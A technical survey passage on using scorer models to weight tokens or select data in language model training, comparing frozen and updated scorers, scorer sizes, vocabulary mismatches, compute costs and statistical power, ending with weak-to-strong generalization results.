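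Fang and colleagues used a separate model as the scorer when evaluating models. Their measure, LongPPL, averages a model's loss over only the tokens that the scorer identifies as dependent on distant text. When Llama-3.1-8B chose the tokens, LongPPL had a correlation of −0.96 with LongBench scores across a range of models. When each model chose its own tokens, nearly all of them got similar results, between 1.64 and 1.92. A fixed outside scorer was therefore better for comparing models, even though self-scoring worked for training them.

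Their rule selects a token only if its loss is below 2 with the full text and rises by more than 2 with the short text. In the Melquíades sentence, "Mel" fails both conditions because its loss is 3.76 with the full text and rises by 1.08 with the short text. The rule finds tokens that a capable model already predicts from distant text. This suits an evaluation, but the rule could miss dependencies that a model in training has only begun to learn.

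Developers have since applied the same test at 128k tokens, but for selecting documents. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on the open language model of that name, describes scoring 10 billion tokens with Gemma 3 4B, a fairly small model, by comparing its predictions with 4k and 128k tokens of context. The team considered using the results to filter its long documents. Related methods also change the training text rather than the loss. *LongRecipe* (2024) chooses sentences based on how a model's token predictions change when its context window grows, for windows of up to 128k tokens. *EntropyLong* (2025) builds 128k-token sequences around distant passages that measurably improve a prediction, and used 4 billion tokens of them to extend Llama-3-8B's context window.

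There is less evidence on loss weighting itself at these lengths. Helm and colleagues did not test 128k because a single run would have exceeded their computing budget. *RWKV-X* (2025), which describes a hybrid model with a form of attention that needs less computation, used LongCE for a billion tokens of training at 64k, the length Tang and colleagues used in their comparison.

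## Experiments that swap one scorer for another

The most direct test of whether a scorer can be too weak changes only the scorer and keeps the trained model, training text and weighting scheme fixed. If the gap in ability between the scorer and the trained model matters, the trained model should get worse as the scorer shrinks. The run in which a 1.1-billion-parameter model scored tokens for Llama-2-7B couldn't show whether this happens, because the runs with equal-size scorers trained other models.

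Even a clean swap changes more than the scorer's size. A different scorer has usually been trained on different text, and it may not have started from the same parameters as the model being trained. A frozen copy of that model is the scorer most similar to it, and at the start of training the two give nearly the same loss on every token when given the same context.

### Four scorers for Llama-3 8B

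Helm and colleagues repeated their extension of Llama-3 8B from 8k to 32k tokens with three other frozen scorers, all Llama models with the same vocabulary. The table also includes the earlier results with a frozen copy of the model itself as the scorer. The last column is the mean of the three benchmarks.

| Weights | Scorer | MMLU | LongBench | RULER | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | none | 63.44 | 44.37 | 89.87 | 65.89 |
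| Sparse | Llama-3.2 1B | 63.08 | 44.36 | 90.47 | 65.97 |
| Sparse | Llama-3.2 3B | 63.39 | 44.78 | 90.47 | 66.21 |
| Sparse | Llama-3.1 8B | 63.31 | 44.09 | 89.88 | 65.76 |
| Sparse | own copy (8B) | 63.73 | 45.09 | 90.37 | 66.40 |
| Dense | Llama-3.2 1B | 63.47 | 44.85 | 90.52 | 66.28 |
| Dense | Llama-3.2 3B | 63.52 | 44.30 | 90.48 | 66.10 |
| Dense | Llama-3.1 8B | 63.10 | 44.71 | 90.24 | 66.02 |
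| Dense | own copy (8B) | 63.08 | 43.89 | 90.34 | 65.77 |

Helm and colleagues conclude that the size of the scorer "does not matter much", and the averages are consistent with this. The 1B scorer did slightly better than Llama-3.1 8B under both schemes, with an eighth of the parameters. Averaging the sparse and dense results gives 66.1 for the 1B scorer, 66.2 for the 3B scorer, 66.1 for the model's own copy and 65.9 for Llama-3.1 8B, which is no better than the uniform baseline.

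However, weighting had so little effect in these runs that no choice of scorer could have mattered much. The best weighted model beat the baseline by half a point, and all eight weighted averages, each from a single run, lie within 0.64 points of each other. These runs could easily hide a real effect of scorer size, since changing the training text from books to web pages shifted the result of frozen dense weighting by 1.5 points relative to its baseline. The results make it unlikely that a 1B scorer seriously damages an 8B model in a fourfold extension, at least on these three benchmarks. The comparison leaves out BIG-Bench Hard, where dense weighting with a copy of the model itself as scorer had lowered the score by two points.

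How closely the scorer is related to the trained model may matter more than its size. With sparse weights, a copy of the trained model gave the best average. The 3B scorer produced about three fifths of that gain, the 1B scorer about a sixth, and Llama-3.1 8B none. Llama-3.1 8B is as large as the trained model, so its size can't explain the lack of gain.

A plausible reason is that when the scorer is a copy of the model, the two losses differ at first mainly because one model has more text in its context. Any other scorer adds differences unrelated to distant text. In an invented example, the trained model's loss on a token is 1.0 with or without the distant text, and a 1B scorer's loss is 2.2 because it has learned fewer facts. The absolute score is 1.2, higher than the 1.08 that "Mel" received in the Melquíades sentence. A sparse scheme would select tokens like this in place of some that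 do depend on distant text.

With dense weights, however, the model's own copy had the lowest average of the four scorers, and the other three all beat the baseline. Irrelevant differences between the models should distort dense weights too, though less severely. How closely a scorer is related to the model therefore explains only half of the results in the table, and chance could explain them all.

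### Frozen and moving weights in fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues kept each weighting rule fixed but swapped the source of its probabilities, using either the frozen pretrained model or the model being fine-tuned, whose probabilities change as it learns. The two models start out identical, so they don't differ in size or origin.

The first experiment fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 10,000 multiple-choice medical questions. Each rule in the table keeps half of the tokens, ranked either by the probability of the actual token or by entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token. Each figure is the average accuracy on three medical tests.

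| Tokens kept | Scores from the model in training | Scores from the frozen model | Gain from freezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable half | 27.32 | 30.59 | 3.27 |
| Least probable half | 33.78 | 35.68 | 1.90 |
| Highest-entropy half | 31.04 | 33.91 | 2.87 |
| Lowest-entropy half | 24.27 | 27.37 | 3.10 |

Freezing helped under every rule, but the choice of rule mattered more. Two of the four frozen rules still did worse than ordinary fine-tuning without selection, which raised the model's score from 31.40 to 33.37.

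Wang and colleagues report a score of 35.81 for weighting every token by its frozen probability and 35.68 for training only on the least probable half, even though the first rule puts the most weight on the tokens that the second discards. These similar scores complicate their argument that tokens with a high frozen probability fit what the model already knows and are safer to learn from.

The evidence from mathematics is much stronger. Seven models each trained for one pass over 100,000 worked solutions, with every token weighted by its probability. They answered each test problem 16 times. The table gives their average accuracy and the share of problems they solved at least once, first with token weights that changed during training and then with frozen ones.

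| Trained model | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.5 → 15.9 | 44.3 → 46.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct-1.5B | 19.0 → 21.7 | 43.8 → 52.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.4 → 31.4 | 54.2 → 63.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 20.6 → 19.6 | 45.3 → 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.9 → 39.7 | 53.9 → 68.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.4 → 36.7 | 57.4 → 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32.5 → 32.8 | 54.3 → 63.0 |

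All seven models solved more problems at least once with frozen weights, but average accuracy rose clearly for only two. Freezing mostly preserved the variety of a model's answers, so repeated tries were more likely to include a correct one. Wang and colleagues repeated both versions with three random seeds for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The share of problems solved at least once averaged 55.0 percent with moving weights and 68.5 percent with frozen ones, with standard deviations of about one point. All the comparisons in the Llama-3 experiments are much less secure.

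The same pattern held for three other published weighting rules, tested on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Switching them to probabilities from a frozen model raised the share of problems solved at least once by 0.8, 4.6 and 5.6 points. Average accuracy rose slightly for two of the rules and fell by 1.2 points for the third.

### Why freezing helped

Token weights that change during training can reinforce themselves, making favoured tokens ever more probable, as in the idealised calculation by Hu and colleagues. Wang and colleagues tracked this effect on 64 held-out medical examples, dividing the answer tokens into five groups by their original probability. Typical probabilities rose close to 1 in the highest groups and fell toward 0 in the lowest. The correlation between current and original probabilities dropped to about 0.8 early in training. Ordinary fine-tuning also changed the probabilities, but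 less.

The scorer also has to be frozen early enough. Another test used a scorer that had been partly fine-tuned with moving weights before it was frozen. After as few as 2,000 training examples, it was a substantially worse guide than the original model, and with more training it became worse than moving weights. A scorer that averaged the trained model's parameters over time generally worked better the more slowly it changed, but it never beat the original model.

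Feedback probably doesn't fully explain why freezing the scorer helps. Under a rule that keeps the least probable half of the tokens, a moving scorer should drop a token once the model has learned it, which works against the feedback. Freezing the scorer still gained 1.9 points under that rule in a small experiment.

Drift in the trained model affects the two methods differently, so these results need not conflict with the Phi-2 extension. There, the frozen scorer did worse than self-scoring, possibly because the trained model had drifted away from it. The frozen rules here use only the scorer's probabilities, so changes in the trained model cannot affect a token's weight. Excess loss subtracts one model's loss from the other's, so any change in the trained model alters the score, even if the change is unrelated to what the model could learn from the token.

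The conditions were also easier, since both models received the same context and the mathematics runs used at most about 200 million tokens, compared with about a billion for Phi-2. Fine-tuning of this kind is meant to add a skill without damaging what the model already knows, so the original model's probabilities remain relevant throughout. But a model learning to use a longer context window needs an ability that its original version lacks, so we can't conclude from the success of frozen weights in fine-tuning that a frozen scorer suits a long extension.

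### Larger scorers for smaller models

A larger scorer did worse than a frozen copy of the trained model in a test by Wang and colleagues, which suggests that the scorer's ability isn't what matters most. They used their probability rule to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. With its own frozen copy as the scorer, the model solved 63.7 percent of problems at least once, and its average accuracy was 31.4 percent. With the 7-billion-parameter version as the scorer, those figures were 59.9 and 30.4 percent.

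Training on relevant material can make up for a scorer being less closely related to the model it guides. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, a math-trained scorer of the same size gave slightly better results than a copy of the model itself. Average accuracy was 17.0 against 15.9, and the score for problems solved at least once was 47.3 against 46.1. These gains are small enough that they need repeat runs to confirm them.

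The experiments by Pang and colleagues described earlier show a larger reversal. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on tokens with high excess loss, using one of two scorers: an 8-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model or a copy of the 3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 10,000 examples from the same data pool. The larger scorer itself averaged 52.9 over seven tests and the smaller one 48.8, but training with the smaller scorer produced better models. Training with the larger scorer gave an average of about 49, slightly below the 49.9 from training on every token. Training with the smaller one gave 51.5 when the method ranked tokens within each example and 52.0 when it ranked them across the whole dataset.

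Most of the gap comes from TyDiQA, a set of questions in several languages, where the trained model scored about 39 with the larger scorer and 53 with the smaller one. Without that test, selection with the larger scorer beats training on every token by 0.7 points and trails selection with the smaller scorer by 0.4 to 1.2. The larger scorer itself got 21.6 on TyDiQA, about half the smaller scorer's result. The test measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer, so a model tuned for conversation may lose points for its style. If so, the smaller scorer's advantage came largely from having learned what answers in this data pool look like.

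This fits the RHO-1 results, in which the scorer's training text accounted for most of the gain. The smaller scorer shared both its starting parameters and its training data with the model it guided, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. Testing a third scorer, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same 10,000 examples, would help separate the effect of size from the effect of training on that data.

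### Scorers that change during fine-tuning

A frozen scorer can't improve, so Pang and colleagues also tried updating it. They split 50,000 examples into five parts and trained the first scorer on every token of part one. That scorer selects tokens in part two and then trains on them, which turns it into the scorer for part three, and so on. After part five, the scorer is the finished model. (The paper's text compares each scorer with the original base model, while its pseudocode uses the previous scorer.)

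With the updated scorer, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 53.0, against 52.0 with the best version of the frozen scorer. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 59.2 with the updated scorer and 58.9 with the frozen one, and Mistral 7B averaged 55.0 and 55.2. Only the first difference is large enough to be interesting, and updating the scorer doesn't fully explain it because the two procedures train different models. With a frozen scorer, a fresh copy of the base model learns from the selected tokens, whereas in the updated version the scorer itself continues training after seeing all of part one.

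Updating the scorer made the results more uneven. Between the first and last rounds, the smaller Llama model's score rose from 45.5 to 51.1 on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, and from 50.1 to 56.4 on TyDiQA, but fell from 57.3 to 56.2 on MMLU. Pang and colleagues had predicted something like this. Each round improves a scorer where it already selects well, but trains it on more of the wrong tokens where it selects badly. Updated scorers in the earlier image experiments had similar trouble with mislabelled examples.

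Qin and colleagues use an earlier version of the model being trained instead of a separate scorer. They compared their method with both frozen-scorer rankings and with the updated scorer. The table gives averages over ten tests, and its fifth column shows the better of the results from the global ranking and the updated scorer.

| Trained model | Every token | Random tokens | Frozen scorer, ranked within examples | Global ranking or updated scorer | Earlier version plus attention |
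|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B | 50.35 | 49.82 | 51.65 | 51.87 | 52.50 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 57.49 | 57.42 | 59.01 | 59.14 | 59.44 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 59.73 | 58.72 | 58.49 | 58.83 | 60.48 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 64.50 | 64.62 | 64.80 | 64.87 | 65.84 |

The separate scorers helped both Llama models but barely helped the larger Qwen model and lowered the smaller one's average score. For Qwen-2.5 7B, they did about as well as choosing the same share of tokens at random, so they apparently gave no useful guidance. The Llama gains were also narrow. For the 3-billion-parameter model, ranking within examples added 13 points across the ten tests combined, 11 of them from TyDiQA.

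The method that scores tokens with an earlier version of the model had the best average for all four models, but this doesn't show that the earlier version is the better scorer. Half of each token's score came from attention, measured as how strongly the token draws on the user's prompt in one of the model's deeper layers. When Qin and colleagues used the loss comparison alone at three model sizes, it beat training on every token each time, but combining it with attention did better. Their loss comparison can also reverse the excess-loss ranking, as described earlier, so the methods differ in more than the choice of scorer.

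### Scorers that choose whole documents or images

The methods so far in this section score individual tokens, but small scorers have been used for longer to choose whole training examples. In *Bad Students Make Great Teachers*, Evans, Pathak and colleagues (2023) used small proxy models to estimate how learnable each example was for much larger vision models. An image classifier matched the results of training on uniformly sampled examples with 46 percent fewer updates, and a model that learns from images and captions did so with 51 percent fewer. Total computation, including the scoring, fell by up to 25 percent.

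Choosing examples is probably easier for a weak scorer than choosing tokens. A document's score averages over hundreds or thousands of tokens, so many of the scorer's mistakes on single tokens cancel out, but mistakes that affect a whole kind of text, such as those a small model makes on code, do not.

*AttentionInfluence* (Hua, Wu and colleagues, 2025) directly compares scorer sizes for language. It scores documents by the effect of disabling some of a model's attention heads, the components that pass information between positions in a text, rather than by excess loss. The method picks the 5 percent of heads that are most active when the model copies a requested sentence from its context, disables them, and measures how much the model's loss on each document rises as a fraction of the original loss. A large rise suggests that predicting the document depends on those heads, which Hua and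 colleagues take as a sign that it involves reasoning. Since both losses come from one model, differences between model families can't distort the measured rise.

A scorer with 1.3 billion parameters ranked a corpus of 241 billion tokens, comparing documents only within the same domain. A 7-billion-parameter model then trained for a trillion tokens on the full corpus plus an extra copy of the top fifth of documents. It averaged 45.26 on 19 tests, compared with 44.51 for a model trained on the corpus alone. With a 7-billion-parameter scorer, the average was 45.57.

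Increasing the scorer's size more than fivefold raised the average score across 19 tests by 0.31 points. Nearly two thirds of that gain came from C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, although the corpus contains very little Chinese. On the other 18 tests, the larger scorer's average advantage was 0.12 points, because losses in science questions and coding largely offset gains in school mathematics and general knowledge. Each figure comes from one training run.

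The two scorers selected different documents. In samples judged by GPT-4o, the larger scorer's choices involved reasoning more often in all four domains. For educational web pages, the share was 58 percent, compared with 49 percent for the smaller scorer. The mathematical documents it chose were also more than twice as long on average. These differences had little effect on the finished model, perhaps because both runs also trained on the whole corpus several times. Hua and colleagues similarly suspect that the 7-billion-parameter model had already learned much of what it could from the corpus.

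### Scorers with a different vocabulary

The losses of two models with different vocabularies don't match up token by token, but a developer can compare them over longer stretches of text. The developer finds the places where both models have a token boundary, adds up each model's losses between one shared boundary and the next, and subtracts one total from the other. Adding is valid because the probability of a sequence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its loss is the sum of their losses.

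This gives one score for the whole stretch, which must then be converted into weights for the tokens inside it. In the Melquíades sentence, the trained model's losses on the four pieces of the name add up to about 3.8, nearly all of it on "Mel". Suppose a scorer with another vocabulary treats the name as a single token and has a loss of 4.9. The difference of −1.1 belongs almost entirely to "Mel", but dividing it equally would give each piece about −0.28, and a sparse scheme might then drop them all. Giving every piece the full score would fill three places in the selection with tokens that the model already predicts almost perfectly. Dividing the score in proportion to the trained model's own losses would work here, but it assumes that the same parts of a word are hard for both models to predict.

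A second error occurs even where the tokens look identical. Suppose two models both assign a probability of 0.3 to "book" as the next word and 0.3 to "books". The trained model has a separate token for each word. The scorer has no token for "books" and splits it into "book" and "s", so it gives the token "book" a probability of 0.6. If the next word is "book", the trained model's loss on that token is 1.20 and the scorer's is 0.51. The excess loss is 0.69, even though both models give the word the same probability.

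The next token cancels this error. The scorer still assigns some probability to an "s" at that point, which raises its loss by 0.69 and makes the next token's excess loss too low by the same amount. Comparing whole words or phrases therefore removes much of the error, but loses some of the detail that token weighting is meant to provide.

Another, smaller problem is that most vocabularies can split the same text into tokens in several ways, such as one long token or several short ones. A model's loss normally counts only the standard split, so it slightly overstates how surprising the text is, by an amount that varies between vocabularies.

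Scoring whole documents removes the need to match the scorer's tokens to the trained model's. Hua et al.'s score compares two losses from the same model, so the trained model can use any tokenizer. For token weighting, Helm et al. and Pang et al. chose scorers that share the trained model's vocabulary, and their experiments don't measure how much token-alignment errors would affect training.

That choice also limits what the swaps can show about the effect of using a related scorer. Models that share a vocabulary usually come from the same developer and often have similar training data. Even the least related scorers in the Llama-3 comparison were Llama models, so a scorer from an unrelated family could make a considerably larger difference than the half-point found there.

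## Tests at equal computing cost

Almost every comparison so far gave the weighted model and the uniform baseline the same number of training steps. This measures how much a model learns per step, but a developer with a fixed computing budget could use the scorer's share to train the baseline for longer. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a hypothetical example in *When Data Selection Pays for Itself*. Two plans each get 100 units of training, and the one with selected data scores higher, but selecting the data took another 20 units. If the whole budget is 100 units, that plan has only 80 left for training and might no longer score higher.

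They also give a simple condition for when selection plus training costs less than training on everything. Let α be the share of training tokens that the model processes, and ρ the cost of selection divided by the cost of a full training run. The total is lower when

ρ < 1 − α

Methods that discard whole documents can meet this condition, because the model being trained never processes the discarded text. In token weighting, the model processes every token, so α is 1 and any scoring adds to the computation of ordinary training. To justify the extra computation, the weights must produce a better model or let the developer stop training earlier.

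### What a frozen scorer costs

A scorer can require extra compute for its own training, a pass over the corpus, and additional forward passes through the model being trained, as well as memory for a second model.

If we count a backward pass as two forward passes, training on a token takes the equivalent of three forward passes and scoring it takes one. Lin and colleagues trained their mathematics scorers on half a billion tokens for three epochs, then used them to score about 14 billion tokens. The table shows the compute for each step as a share of the compute for the main training run of 15 billion tokens.

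| Cost | Scorer as large as the trained model | TinyLlama scoring for Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Training the scorer | 10% | 2% |
| Scoring the corpus once | 31% | 5% |
| Total | 41% | 7% |

The last column assumes that TinyLlama trained on the curated text, which the paper doesn't confirm.

Lin and colleagues write that their method drops tokens "without incurring additional costs during pretraining". This is true of the training step, since the forward pass already computes the trained model's losses, but the claim excludes everything in the table.

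The omission hardly matters for TinyLlama. Ordinary training on 15 billion tokens raised its average by only 8 points, so 41 percent more training would not have closed a gap of 16.5 points. The omission could matter for Llama-2, which gained 12 points from ordinary training, or about 0.8 per billion tokens. Seven percent more training would add about a billion tokens, and the small scorer's advantage was 0.9 points. Later tokens probably improve the model less than earlier ones, but the extra training might have matched much of that advantage.

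Methods that pick whole examples from a larger batch need extra forward passes. Fan and Jaggi give the forward computation for T steps of RHO-LOSS as

T · C₁ · (B + b) + T · C₂ · B

Here B is the number of candidates per step, b is the number selected, and C₁ and C₂ are the amounts of compute needed for a forward pass through the large and small models. With 320 candidates, 32 selected and the small model's losses already stored, each step takes 352 forward passes through the large model. The backward pass adds the equivalent of 64 more, for a total of 416. An ordinary step takes the equivalent of 96, so a step with selection uses about 4.3 times as much compute.

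Fan and Jaggi avoid the extra passes by fixing the order of the data in advance, but their estimate of the remaining overhead leaves out the scorer's training. The scorer has 82 million parameters and trained for as many steps as the 124-million-parameter main model, so its training took about two thirds as much computation, judging by parameter count.

A developer can also skip the advance scoring and keep both models in memory during training. The increase in memory use should be smaller than the doubling Helm and colleagues describe, because a frozen model doesn't need the gradients and optimizer data that take up much of the memory in training.

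### Why skipped tokens save so little

Lin and colleagues' results table lists 10.5 billion training tokens for their Mistral model and 15 billion for the baseline. The smaller figure counts only the tokens included in the loss, not all the tokens the model processed.

The backward pass also has to cover most of the skipped tokens. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each attention layer computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value, which later tokens draw on. Suppose the name "Melquíades" has zero weight in the loss but a later "he" does not. Predicting "he" uses the name's keys and values, so the backward pass carries the error on "he" back to the name's position and down through the layers below.

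Chai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Full Efficiency of Token Filtering in Large Language Model Training*, estimate that dropping 40 percent of the tokens when training TinyLlama cuts the backward pass by 1.8 percent and total training time by 1.2 percent. The savings are small because dropping tokens reduces the work in only the last of the model's 22 layers.

Centrifuge saves more computation by blocking the errors that would flow back through the keys and values of skipped tokens. It can then remove those tokens from the matrices in the backward pass and multiply smaller ones. PyTorch's existing routines for matrices with many zeros are faster than ordinary multiplication only when more than 95 percent of the tokens are dropped, and they are ten times slower at 40 percent. With half of the tokens dropped, Centrifuge cut training time by 18 to 35 percent on eight models of 1.1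 to 40 billion parameters.

Blocking those errors changes what the model learns, because the update no longer reflects how the skipped tokens could have been more useful as context. This did no visible harm in the mathematics runs, which used sequences of 2,048 tokens. The training loss matched that of ordinary token selection, and TinyLlama averaged 27.3 on nine tests, compared with 17.8 when it trained on every token. The change could do more damage in context extension, where the model must learn to use distant tokens and a sparse scheme would skip many of them.

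The reported savings also exclude the time spent running the scorer. Chai and colleagues used scorers with the same design as the trained model, so scoring should take about as long as the forward pass they measured. If all of that time is added to a single training run, seven of the eight models train more slowly than they would with ordinary training.

A smaller scorer can make Centrifuge faster than ordinary training, even with scoring time included. Training Llama-3.1-8B took 1,558 seconds per million tokens with ordinary training and 1,064 with Centrifuge, excluding scoring. Scoring with a model of the same size would bring the Centrifuge total to about 1,584 seconds. In Helm and colleagues' experiments, a 1-billion-parameter scorer took 55 percent as long as an 8-billion-parameter one. At that ratio, the total would be about 1,350 seconds, 13 percent less than ordinary training.

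### BERT under a fixed time budget

Before token selection was used in language model pretraining, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) tested RHO-LOSS and five other methods meant to speed up training in *No Train No Gain*. They tested the selection methods on a 120-million-parameter version of BERT, an older type of language model that fills in hidden words. Each run was limited to 6, 12 or 24 hours on one graphics card, and they converted times from other machines to that standard. The table gives average scores on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language tests, with standard deviations over three random seeds.

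| Budget | GLUE, baseline | GLUE, RHO-LOSS | SuperGLUE, baseline | SuperGLUE, RHO-LOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 77.1 ± 0.2 | 75.7 ± 0.1 | 57.8 ± 0.9 | 57.6 ± 1.1 |
| 12 hours | 77.8 ± 0.2 | 76.5 ± 1.3 | 58.5 ± 1.1 | 57.8 ± 0.6 |
| 24 hours | 78.3 ± 1.1 | 77.8 ± 0.2 | 58.6 ± 1.2 | 58.7 ± 0.7 |

RHO-LOSS was clearly worse on GLUE at 6 hours. By 24 hours the gap was half a point, with a standard error of about 0.65, so it can't be distinguished from zero with three seeds. RHO-LOSS had no clear advantage at any budget, even though the budgets excluded the time spent training the scorer (6 hours, as long as the shortest run) and scoring the corpus. Kaddour and colleagues excluded both because many later runs could share them.

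They also ran a 12-hour version that didn't count the time spent on selection, so RHO-LOSS got as many training steps as the baseline. It chose 1,536 sequences from every 15,360, which in practice made training take about 5.3 times as long. Its validation loss was slightly better than the baseline's, at 2.19 against 2.21, but its GLUE score was worse, at 77.2 against 77.8. Overhead therefore can't be the whole explanation, because the selected examples were barely more useful than random ones in this setting.

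Kaddour and colleagues also point out that a careless comparison can make a baseline look slow. Training usually shrinks the learning rate toward zero, and a model tends to perform best only at the end of that schedule. Suppose two methods both run for 100,000 steps, but one finishes in 16 hours and the other in 24. A comparison at hour 16 sets a finished model against one that is still receiving large updates. The slower method might have done just as well with a 16-hour schedule. Kaddour and colleagues found this problem in the original papers on four of the six methods, not including RHO-LOSS. To avoid it, they tied the learning rate to elapsed time, so every run finished its schedule within its budget.

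A related problem affects the claim that selective training matched ordinary training on two mathematics tests with a tenth of the tokens. The ordinary run followed a schedule planned for 15 billion tokens, and a shorter run with its own schedule might have reached nearly the same accuracy much sooner. The comparison of final scores avoids this problem because both runs processed the same number of tokens.

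A fair defense of token selection is that the BERT study tested a different method. It selected whole sequences of 128 tokens, using a scorer trained on ordinary held-out text, while Lin and colleagues selected single tokens, using a scorer trained on curated text. Selecting tokens also avoids the extra forward passes that made RHO-LOSS slow.

These differences don't show that token selection would do better with equal compute. In Bal and colleagues' rerun, with scorers trained on ordinary text, token selection was slower and not clearly more accurate. The scorer trained on curated text is more promising, but the TinyLlama run that adds this text to the corpus is missing. To match the compute used with the curated scorer, that run would have to last about 41 percent longer than the original baseline.

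### Selecting whole examples within one budget

Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, provide much broader evidence from fine-tuning. They trained more than 600 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and counted both selection and training toward the same compute limit. The selection method that needed the least computation counted words shared with the target task, and another compared texts using a small embedding model. The two that needed the most used a 7-billion-parameter scorer, one measuring its perplexity on each example and the other its gradients. Perplexity scoring took about 35 times as much computation as the embedding method, and gradient scoring took more than five times as much as perplexity scoring.

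With equal amounts of training data, the gradient method did best. With equal total computation, the methods that need little computation did best for trained models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the more demanding ones overtook them only at 70 billion. Yin and Rush estimate that perplexity scoring becomes worth its computation when the trained model is about five times as large as the scorer, and gradient scoring at about ten times. They extrapolated both ratios from curves fitted to the smaller models.

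The break-even ratio for token weighting could be much higher than fivefold. Scoring takes one forward pass here too, but when Yin and Rush drop an example, they save all the compute of training on it, while token weighting saves almost none on a dropped token. The trained models in the small-scorer runs were six to eight times as large as their scorers, which is above the fivefold ratio but may not be enough for token weighting to break even.

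Reusing the scores lowers the compute needed per run. Yin and Rush found that gradient selection with a 7-billion-parameter scorer matched the best of the less compute-intensive methods when 10 target tasks shared the compute used for selection, and beat them when 20 did. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) concludes more generally that compute-intensive selection is justified only when its compute is spread over enough later training.

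Selection can also save more computation than it uses within one pretraining run. Luo and colleagues cite results for MATES, which trains a model to estimate how useful each piece of data is and updates its choices as pretraining proceeds. For a 1-billion-parameter model, MATES matched the results of random selection with 43.3 percent of the computation, including the computation used for selection. Selection took 11.5 percent of the total computation, compared with 21.7 percent for a 410-million-parameter model. A small selector takes a smaller share of the computation as the trained model grows, and the same should be true of a small token scorer.

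The best selection of data may depend on the computing budget. *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* (2025) describes a method that searches for the data, and the amount of it, that will give the lowest validation loss after a fixed number of training steps. The best token weighting may also depend on the budget, so a κ tuned on a short run could be wrong for a long one.

### Would more ordinary training close the gap?

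For token weighting itself, the best timing figures come from the Llama-3 context extension. Helm and colleagues report that, compared with uniform training, total time was 1.24 times as long with a frozen 8-billion-parameter scorer, 1.13 times with the 1-billion-parameter scorer, and 1.27 times with self-scoring. Based on parameter count alone, the small scorer should have added only about 4 percent, so counting operations would have greatly understated the 13 percent it did add.

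These factors appear to include scoring time only for the text each run used, and the 240 training steps covered only 44 percent of the corpus. If the time to score the whole corpus (17 hours with the large scorer, 9.3 with the small one) were counted against a single 30-hour run, the factors would rise to about 1.57 and 1.31. If four runs on the same sequences shared the scores, the large scorer would add 6 percent to each run's computing time instead of 24 percent. Runs that use self-scoring can't share scores this way, because the scores change with the model.

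The uniform baseline could train for 31 more steps in the computing time used with the small scorer, or 58 more in the time used with the large one. Its average score rose from 59.45 to 65.89 over the first 240 steps. If it kept improving at the same average rate, the extra steps would add 0.8 or 1.5 points. Both gains are larger than the scorers' leads over the baseline, which were at best 0.39 points for the small scorer and 0.51 for the large one.

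But improvement usually slows down. If the baseline had already made 90 percent of its eventual gain and was approaching its limit exponentially, the extra steps would add only about 0.2 or 0.3 points, roughly half of each gap. Helm and colleagues' tables give scores only from before training and after the last step, so they don't show which assumption is closer to the truth. Another uniform run of 298 steps, with a learning-rate schedule planned for that length, would help show this, and the corpus has more than enough unused text for it.

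### How many runs a half-point gap needs

A single longer run wouldn't settle the question if scores vary by half a point from one random seed to the next. A standard formula gives the number of runs needed for each method:

n ≈ 16 · s² / d²

Here s is the standard deviation between runs and d is the true difference between the methods. With n runs of each method, a test at the usual 5 percent significance level has an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The table applies the formula to a difference of half a point, with a slight correction for small numbers of runs. The last column assumes 30 hours per run on the same eight processors and excludes scoring.

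| Standard deviation between runs | Runs per method | Total time for both methods |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 4 | 10 days |
| 0.5 points | 17 | 6 weeks |
| 1.0 point | 64 | 160 days |

Helm and colleagues report no repeated runs, so we don't know which row applies. In the BERT study, standard deviations on GLUE ranged from 0.1 to 1.3 points for the baseline and RHO-LOSS. The Llama-3 scores might vary less because every run starts from the same trained model and lasts only 240 steps.

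Three seeds also give a poor estimate of the noise. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a measured standard deviation of 0.2 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.3, a range that covers the whole table. A research team would do well to repeat the uniform baseline perhaps ten times before comparing any scorers. That would take about 12 days and show whether the full comparison is feasible.

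## Small scorers in preference training and in removing unwanted knowledge

The scorers described so far estimate what a larger model can still learn. A small model's scores can also reflect what people want from the larger model, such as which of two answers is better or which subjects it shouldn't know about. These scorers work in a similar way, but their mistakes have different consequences.

### Training on a weak model's labels

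This line of work began at OpenAI with the question of how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) let a weak model stand in for the people. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and then fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. They also trained the larger model on correct labels, which gave them a ceiling. Their main measure is the performance gap recovered:

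gap recovered = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (ceiling − weak model)

If the weak model scores 60, the strong model scores 75 and the ceiling is 90, the strong model has recovered half of the gap. A value of zero means the strong model did no better than its supervisor.

The models came from the GPT-4 family and differed in pretraining compute by up to seven orders of magnitude. On 22 language classification tasks, strong models recovered more than 20 percent of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, strong models recovered over 40 percent when the two models were close in size but almost nothing with the smallest supervisors. Larger strong models also recovered less than smaller ones on these puzzles. Results were worst on reward modeling (predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer), where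 strong models usually recovered about 10 percent.

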